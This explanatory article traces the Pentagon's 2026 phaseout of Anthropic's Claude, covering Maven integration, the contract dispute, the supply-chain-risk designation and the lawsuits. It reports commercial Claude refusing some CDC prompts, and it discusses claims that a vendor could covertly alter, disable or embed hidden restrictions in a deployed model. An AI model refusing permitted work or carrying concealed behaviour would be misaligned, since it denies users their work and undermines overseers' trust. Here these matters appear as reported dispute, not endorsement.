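# The Pentagon's phaseout of Anthropic's Claude, February to October 2026

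## How Claude came into the Pentagon's systems, 2024 to 2025

In early October 2026 the US Department of Defense said that it had stopped using the products of Anthropic, an American AI company, including its model Claude. The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, had announced a six-month phaseout on 27 February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. It had also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from Anthropic endangers national security. The Pentagon planned to finish the phaseout by the end of August. It needed longer because Claude was built into several of its systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the BBC's.

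Claude is a family of large language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described such models as systems that learn patterns and associations in language from massive datasets and then quickly produce responses resembling a human's. The order came in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the designation. The user gives the model a prompt, such as a question, a document or a long set of instructions, and the model returns text. If the user also gives it tools, such as a search function or access to another program, Claude can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without new instructions at each one.

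The military used Claude largely as a part of other software, rather than as the kind of chatbot most people know. Software with a built-in model writes much of the prompt itself, adds data from its own stores, and shows the answer in its own windows, so the user may never deal with the model directly. Removing a built-in model takes more work than closing an office's chatbot accounts, because engineers have to connect a replacement, adjust the prompts to suit it, and test the whole program again.

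### Maven and the language model inside it

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, or Maven, the platform on which the Pentagon organizes intelligence and other data. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The Pentagon founded Project Maven, the wider program behind the platform, in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, stepped in soon afterwards and now builds and operates the platform. From 2022, two government offices shared the program. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled imagery, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the licenses and managed the functions that work on text.

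By May 2025 Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, extrapolating from Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months. The platform's reach is less in doubt. By March 2026 every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations in each region, used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

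Maven puts drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. The command responsible for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Analysts used to go from one system to the next for this material, and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. From the map, an operator can now select a target, compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

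Much of the AI in this chain does not involve Claude. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, scan the video and satellite feeds and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A person then confirms or rejects each label. Language models are used in a separate layer, which Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe several tools in that layer. One lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Another provides assistants that can draw on an organization's own information and tools, and a third lets staff build small functions around a language model without writing code. There is also a library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which users can search with the help of a language model.

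Palantir's demonstrations show roughly how a query runs. In one that Wired described and NDTV summarized, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery. The analyst asks about it in ordinary language through a chat window. AIP connects the question to the military's data and passes it to a model such as Claude. The model returns text that describes what the data contain or, in a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, lists possible courses of action. The analyst then decides whether to pursue any of it. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the geospatial agency, has also described language models searching thousands of detections from the computer-vision models for patterns over time, which no analyst could do by eye.

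These are a vendor's demonstrations, and the one from 2023 showed features that Palantir was still planning. They show where the model fits in the system, but not how often analysts relied on it or how carefully they checked its answers. An unnamed official of the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS gives no measurement to support either number. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Those exercises mostly took place before Claude was added to the platform, so the result can't be credited to Claude.

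### From first use to the 2025 agreements

The District Court for the Northern District of California found that US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that they would offer Claude to those agencies together. Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon the computers and Palantir the software that the agencies already worked with. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) lists the intended uses as processing large amounts of data, finding patterns and trends, reviewing documents, and preparing for operations when time is short. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that Claude would run in a Palantir system accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers secret material.

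That accreditation gave Anthropic a position that no competitor had. Palantir's commercial customers pick a language model from a catalog, but Maven runs on classified networks, where very few models were available. CSIS credits Anthropic with being the first of the leading AI developers to put its models there. Claude became the language model in Maven and was still in place when US forces used the platform in the Iran war of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon came to use Claude mainly through Palantir. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told the magazine.

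In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models that Anthropic made for national-security users, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced them publicly on 6 June. Only people who work in classified environments could use them. According to Anthropic, the models were better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, languages that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. The most practical change was that Claude Gov refused less often when a user gave it classified information. Anthropic trains its commercial models to be wary of such material, so they may decline to work with it.

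In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against the company, but the District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency considered Claude's limits malicious or even negligent.

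Anthropic also needed two kinds of official approval, one of which was for the company itself. After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that checks contractors, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. The court's order doesn't date the clearance, but indicates that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were already in force at the time.

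The other kind concerned the cloud services on which Claude ran. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security standards for cloud services that federal agencies use. Its High level is for the government's most sensitive unclassified data, such as police, health and financial records, where a breach could do what FedRAMP's *Important Considerations* calls "severe or catastrophic" harm. The Pentagon adds its own Impact Levels, which are set out in the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks. Level 4 permits controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government may not freely release. Level 5 permits controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, along with unclassified national-security systems. Level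 6 permits information classified up to Secret, and separate rules cover anything above that.

The court dates Claude's approval for FedRAMP High and for Levels 4 and 5 to June 2025. The approval covered two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. It applied to their use through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers AI models from several companies, in the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) is dated 23 May, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) followed on 11 June, so June is probably when Anthropic announced the approval rather than when it took effect. Such approvals certify a cloud service, not the model that runs on it, as Anthropic explains on a help page.

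The June approval widened Claude's use in unclassified work but did not affect its use in Maven, where it already ran at a higher level through Palantir. Amazon's notice also listed the same approval for two of Meta's Llama models, so by the middle of 2025 the Pentagon had alternatives to Claude on unclassified systems but hardly any on classified ones.

The largest agreement came on 14 July 2025, when CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military missions. The government could spend up to $200 million on each award. Under its two-year prototype agreement, Anthropic was to work with Pentagon staff to find where its models could help most, build working prototypes and tune them on the department's data. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, announced an agreement to offer Claude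 Gov to all three branches of government.

The July awards nominally put four companies on an equal footing, but only Anthropic had a model at work in the Pentagon's classified systems. The other three did not reach agreements for classified networks until 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Taken literally, his description is too broad, because staff at the commands and headquarters could already use many of the latest models for general purposes through an Army service, according to CDAO's July notice. For classified work, including Maven, it matches what CSIS found.

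### The safeguards, and what Anthropic could see

The District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection that Anthropic puts around the commercial version of Claude. First, Anthropic trains the model before release to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which includes declining some requests. Second, separate software monitors the model in use, detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervenes. Third, customers agree by contract to a usage policy that bars them from using Claude for certain purposes.

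Anthropic also trained and safety-tested Claude Gov, but with different guardrails, so it refused fewer requests. Little of the usual monitoring remained. A tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

The usage policy still applied, but in a looser form. By January 2026, the version accepted by the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other lawsuit, says that to the company's knowledge the Pentagon "did not object" to these two restrictions when it began using Claude Gov. This is one party's account, but the timing of the clearance and the July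 award supports it.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy on Pentagon systems. Commercial customers usually send prompts to computers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, where monitoring software can inspect them. For the Pentagon, Anthropic handed the model over to the department or a prime contractor, and the model then ran in an environment that Anthropic could not enter. The company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. If an analyst had violated the policy, Anthropic would have learned of it only from someone else.

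A deployed model also does not learn from use or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it as a software company would. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a full replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test that model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The company's influence therefore ends at delivery, although the model keeps whatever Anthropic trained into it, including any remaining tendency to refuse.

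The Pentagon argued the opposite in March 2026, when it justified the designation partly by the risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The court's finding rests on evidence that Anthropic submitted, but the government did not rebut that evidence or identify in its own record any technical means by which the company could have interfered.

The Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk in Anthropic before 2 March 2026. It first objected to Anthropic's usage policy in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff commercial AI models for unclassified work. During those talks, the department asked for a contract that would allow all lawful uses.

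## The contract dispute and the order to stop using Claude, September 2025 to February 2026

The talks about GenAI.mil began in September 2025. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage policy with a single term allowing the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic later told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that heard its other lawsuit, that it had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. It still agreed to drop most of its remaining limits, but refused to drop its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human oversight.

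At first the dispute covered only a new service, GenAI.mil. Later in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, the Pentagon demanded the same term for every current and future deployment of Claude and sent partial contract language to match. From then on, a failed deal would also put Claude's existing work in Maven in doubt.

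Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael handled the talks, exchanging emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The two sides also met on 4 December, and their accounts of that meeting conflict. Michael wrote in a March 2026 court declaration that the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines.

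*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes what may be the same conversation. Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States and an Anthropic model that could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

Anthropic denies that it ever asked for an approval role in military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy. The court read Michael's complaint as referring to an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions. Such an offer would have loosened the restrictions, but it could also have put a company executive on the phone in the middle of an attack, which would explain why each side remembers it differently. By 25 February, the company was saying that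 the military could use its systems for missile defense, according to the headline of an NBC News report that Anthropic cites in its legal complaint.

### The January memorandum and the emails

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand on Anthropic to all the Pentagon's AI suppliers in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Without naming Anthropic, he wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

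The rest of the memorandum explains some of the urgency. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force. He made GenAI.mil one of seven priority projects, meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all levels of classification. New models were to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making a model reliably follow human intentions, and Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because it believed nobody could yet do this well enough.

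After the memorandum, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to department policy, and three competitors already held the same kind of award. Hegseth also ordered program managers to buy AI systems in which another company could replace a component without the prime contractor's help. If Maven had already worked that way, the Pentagon would have had much less trouble removing Claude.

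The emails between Amodei and Michael became public on 30 June, through one of the lawsuits. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several of them. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei restated his position. In an email on 15 January, he explained Anthropic's proposed safeguards and wrote that the company had based them on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

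Michael called the safeguards "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected Amodei's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, writing that the Pentagon does not separate the two.

By mid-February the two sides were also arguing about the contract's wording. On 15 February Amodei told Michael in an email that some of Anthropic's intent might have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (excerpted in Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). In a later message, which The Next Web's chronology dates to 26 February, he objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". The website Parameter, citing the Financial Times, attributes the breakdown more specifically to a Pentagon request to delete contract wording about bulk analysis. That report is secondhand, but it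 fits with what Amodei says he feared about surveillance.

Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

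Michael later cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a sign of hostility, but Pentagon officials were also talking to reporters. In mid-February, one official told Axios that the department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand". While still negotiating, officials acknowledged that competing models were "just behind" Claude in specialized government work.

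The Pentagon and Anthropic also argued about a military operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to a software vendor, but he named neither the executive nor the operation. He probably meant the US raid on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, because a Fox News headline of 16 February, which Anthropic cites in its complaint, tied the Pentagon's review of the company to questions about that raid. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used its tools.

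### The ultimatum of 24 February

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth in Washington. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said he would love to work with Anthropic, and called its concerns "understandable". He also told them the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

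Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. (A Pentagon official told reporters the deadline was 5:01.) If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

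Congress passed that law in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. During the Covid-19 pandemic, presidents of both parties used it to speed up the supply of medical goods. The use Hegseth threatened was less usual, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms. He never carried out the threat, so it remained untested whether the law allows the government to remove usage limits from a contract.

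Two days later Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. According to Heck, Hegseth had offered them as alternatives, but a senior official told reporters after the meeting that the Pentagon would carry out both if Anthropic held out. The California court later reasoned similarly that a department that feared sabotage by a company would hardly want to force that company's product into its own systems.

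The threats are consistent with each other if the real problem was dependence, because a customer can badly need a product today and still want to drop its supplier by next year. Michael apparently saw it this way. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reported Michael's recollection of when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access. Another official said the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now".

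Dependence on one supplier is a good reason to find a second, but not to designate the first a supply-chain risk. Congress created that designation for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system.

### Anthropic's case for the two restrictions

A day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused the demand in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He gave quite different reasons for each of the two restrictions.

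Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough to run them, but he did not oppose such weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical for the United States too.

Anthropic's complaint gives a technical reason for objecting to Claude's use in weapons that fire without human oversight. A language model samples from a probability distribution instead of following fixed rules, so the same prompt can produce two different responses, and a confident response can be false. An analyst may catch a mistake in Claude's summary of a report, but nobody would be there to catch one made by such a weapon. Anthropic had also not trained or tested Claude for that use.

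Amodei added that such weapons would lack the judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails the weapons would need did not exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

His main worry about surveillance was what happens when the technology works. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model can combine them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. It can do this automatically for a very large number of people, which no one could do when Congress wrote the surveillance laws.

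A promise to stay within the law did not satisfy him because, as he told Michael by email, the law permits some domestic surveillance. He also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic did not object to lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

### The Pentagon's case, and the replies

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the Pentagon's position in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit. The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Michael had argued during the talks that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In public he called Anthropic's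 limits "not democratic".

The argument is that the military is bound by law and answers to voters through the president, while a vendor's executives have no such accountability for the outcome of a war. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, and that wider access would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". He did not explain what "all lawful purposes" would include, as Fortune (2026) noted, which made it harder to judge how much the two restrictions would constrain the military in practice.

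Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the case more carefully in August for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it can't reasonably become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He was concerned about the uncertainty that such a vendor creates for commanders. Michael's missile example shows how that could matter, since an officer with minutes to act might have to interpret a contract or call Anthropic first.

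Anthropic replied that it had no veto, because it could neither see nor stop what the military did with Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no operation the two restrictions had obstructed. If the department still found them unacceptable, it could choose another vendor, and he repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

The government was still making this argument at a D.C. Circuit hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and that the software might contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess military operations.

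Swingle's second point has some merit, because a model carries whatever its developer trained into it, and a buyer can't tell what that is by examining the finished product. But the same is true of every model the Pentagon might buy instead. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models, and then relied on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

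The Pentagon tests each model before operational use and knows the conditions in which its forces fight, so it can reasonably argue that it could decide for itself whether a model was fit for a given weapon. Anthropic's best response is that it knows how its own models fail and should not have to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe.

The Pentagon's answer on surveillance is weaker. Amodei objected that the law allows too much surveillance, and the Pentagon's promise to obey the law does not address that objection. Its position implies that Congress should tighten the law, and that a contractor should not write its own surveillance rules in the meantime. That is a serious argument about who should decide, but it does not protect the people whose data the government could combine before Congress acts.

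Michael responded to Amodei's statement by writing on X that Amodei "has a God-complex" and wanted to control the US military. Late the same day, employees of OpenAI and Google backed Amodei in an open letter, which Fortune (2026) quoted. They warned that the Pentagon was negotiating with their employers "to try to get them to agree to what Anthropic has refused".

The two sides' drafts may still have been close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had come within inches of a deal. An email from Michael gives this some support, though it seems inconsistent with his other statements that week. On the morning of 4 March, five days after Hegseth had announced the designation, Michael replied to Amodei's latest draft, "I think we are very close here". He had described Anthropic as a hostile party in a memo on 2 March, and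 on 5 March he wrote publicly that the Pentagon had no active negotiation with the company. Being close on wording does not prove that they would have agreed, since the last few words may have been the ones that mattered.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social, his social network, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He wrote that the government would not do business with the company again.

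In the same post he made an exception for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were using Anthropic's products, giving them six months to phase the products out. He did not name the other agencies. He told Anthropic to be helpful during the phaseout and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency", with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it was not. He did not mention a supply-chain risk and gave no orders to private companies other than Anthropic.

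Hegseth posted on X at 5:14 p.m., just after the deadline. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" and immediately forbade any contractor, supplier or partner that does business with the US military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He said the decision was final and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for no more than six months, to allow a "seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service".

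His reasons were Anthropic's "arrogance", its "duplicity" and what he described as an attempt to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He named no flaw in Claude. The California court later held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September, the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in a designation made under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

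Civilian agencies carried out the order more or less immediately. The General Services Administration announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. A State Department official told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. By the end of the following week, Treasury staff could no longer use Anthropic's models.

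The Pentagon could keep using Claude until late August, even though its dispute with Anthropic had caused the order. The delay was necessary because engineers could not remove Claude overnight, but it also weakened the claim of danger. Anthropic later argued in court that the Pentagon could not treat a short notice period as an intolerable risk while keeping the supposedly risky product in military use for half a year. In practice, the two posts combined both of Hegseth's earlier threats, because they labeled the company a risk and ordered it to keep supplying the military.

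Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had no such grace period. He did not define "partner" or "commercial activity", and dozens of companies asked Anthropic what the order meant for them. Some asked whether they could end their contracts. Amazon's position was especially awkward because it supplied the military through its cloud business and owned at least a tenth of Anthropic. Taken literally, the post required Amazon and Palantir to stop doing business with Anthropic that evening, although the Pentagon got Claude largely through those two companies and Hegseth wanted the service to continue for up to six more months.

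## What the supply-chain-risk designation did, March 2026

Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, under two laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713. News reports often date the designation to his post of 27 February, but that post only told the Pentagon to make one and named no law under which it could. On 2 March, Emil Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed. Hegseth made his determination the next day, after a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer.

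On 4 March Anthropic received two letters dated 3 March, one for each law. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had notified the company. Its chief information officer also issued a memorandum ordering the removal of Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the memorandum to 5 March, but TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in support of Anthropic, dates it to 6 March.

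The letters gave hardly any reasons for their conclusions. Anthropic attached the Section 4713 letter to its *Petition for Review* (2026), which opened the D.C. Circuit case on 9 March. The designation covered every Anthropic product and service that fell within the law, took effect immediately and had no end date. Anthropic did not receive the determination behind it until 19 March.

The sequence mattered in court because the government argued that Hegseth's post did not itself designate anyone, and that only the formal process afterwards had legal consequences. The California court called this a close question and did not decide it. In any case, several civilian agencies had already cut off Claude by 3 March.

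### The two laws

Section 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*) and Section 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*) of the US Code both let an agency exclude a supplier that might tamper with its technology, but they differ in scope and procedure. Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
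|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What is at risk | National-security systems | Almost any information technology, including cloud services, and the data on it |
| Who decides | The secretary of defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | The head of an executive agency |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice before the decision, with 30 days to respond |
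| Urgency exception | None | The agency can decide first and give notice later |
| What the agency can exclude | The company, as supplier or subcontractor, from work on those systems | The company, as supplier or subcontractor, from purchases of the technology covered |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |

Congress passed the original version of Section 3252 after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that the global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The law concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Such systems include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. In instructions from 2012, the Pentagon described the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists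 and "other hostile elements".

Congress did not require the Pentagon to warn such a supplier in advance, relying instead on other checks. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. But he may keep his reasons secret, in which case neither a federal court nor the Government Accountability Office can review the exclusion. In Anthropic's case, the government eventually put the whole record on the court's public docket.

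Section 4713 covers far more technology and does not require an adversary to be involved. It also adds the risk that someone may "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. That wording fits an American company more easily, although the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" still suggest bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant the law for deliberate sabotage by hostile actors. In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the D.C. Circuit called the meaning of "supply-chain risk" in Section 4713 one of several "novel and difficult questions".

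Section 4713 has a wider scope but normally gives the company a hearing. The agency must tell the company that it is considering an exclusion, disclose as much of the basis as security allows, and consider any reply it receives within 30 days. Hegseth skipped this stage by invoking an urgent national-security interest, but that exception only postpones the hearing. The agency must still give notice as soon as practicable afterwards, consider the company's answer, and change the decision if appropriate. Anthropic did not report receiving the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration until 4 June, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the designation remained in force.

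Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the two designations had to be challenged in different courts. The California court set aside the Section 3252 designation, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other.

Bloomberg Government reported from the D.C. Circuit hearing that the government had typically reserved the supply-chain-risk label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. Anthropic was an American company with a Top Secret facility clearance. However, neither law exempts American companies, and Section 4713 expressly forbids agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it has foreign owners.

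### Michael's memorandum

Michael's four-page memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation, according to the California court. The Pentagon also had a vendor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but the court found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described. A four-page memorandum that the government filed in the D.C. Circuit, apparently the same one, is titled "Urgent Supply Chain Risk Analysis: Anthropic's Refusal to Permit Lawful AI Use".

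Michael started from the contract. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by restricting the military beyond what the law requires, and that this met the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of that law, which refers to sabotage. Sabotage is normally hidden, and Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract that the Pentagon could read and reject.

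He also argued on technical grounds that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He warned of "drift", meaning Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He added that because nobody can fully see how a model works, a new version might contain a weakness that the Pentagon would miss. He concluded that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

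To show that Anthropic was hostile, Michael described a risk that was "potentially manageable" at first but grew during the negotiations. It rose when Anthropic insisted on its restrictions and again when, by his account, the company demanded an approval role in operations. He accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity and of becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations, even though their contract clearly permitted that use.

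Much of this depended on Anthropic having access to a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, which it did not have. Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March, saying it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

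The remaining possibility was that Anthropic would secretly train something harmful into a future version of Claude. The Pentagon could protect itself by not installing the next version.

The government's remaining argument is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, which made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted his terms. In later filings, the government wrote that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, the court pointed out, signing the contract would not have removed the danger.

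Michael told the D.C. Circuit in March that the Pentagon was still working with counterintelligence and law enforcement officials to learn whether Claude contained technical exploits, including any planted by foreign nationals. By the time of the California ruling in August, the government had not claimed to have found any.

Michael was also an unusual choice to write the assessment. Until December 2024, Section 3252 required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Congress then dropped that requirement, but the Pentagon's regulations still contained it. Michael, who runs research and engineering, explained that his office had taken over supply-chain assessments for AI after reorganizations in 2025. He was assessing the risk Anthropic posed while also negotiating its contract.

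### Who had to stop using Claude

The designation required Pentagon offices to stop buying from Anthropic and to remove its products from their systems during the phaseout. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with the company. Analysts using Claude in Maven saw no change at first, because the model could stay until engineers replaced it.

A software contractor might use Claude to write code for both an Army program and a hospital's billing system. Whether it could use Claude for the Army work depended on which of the two laws applied.

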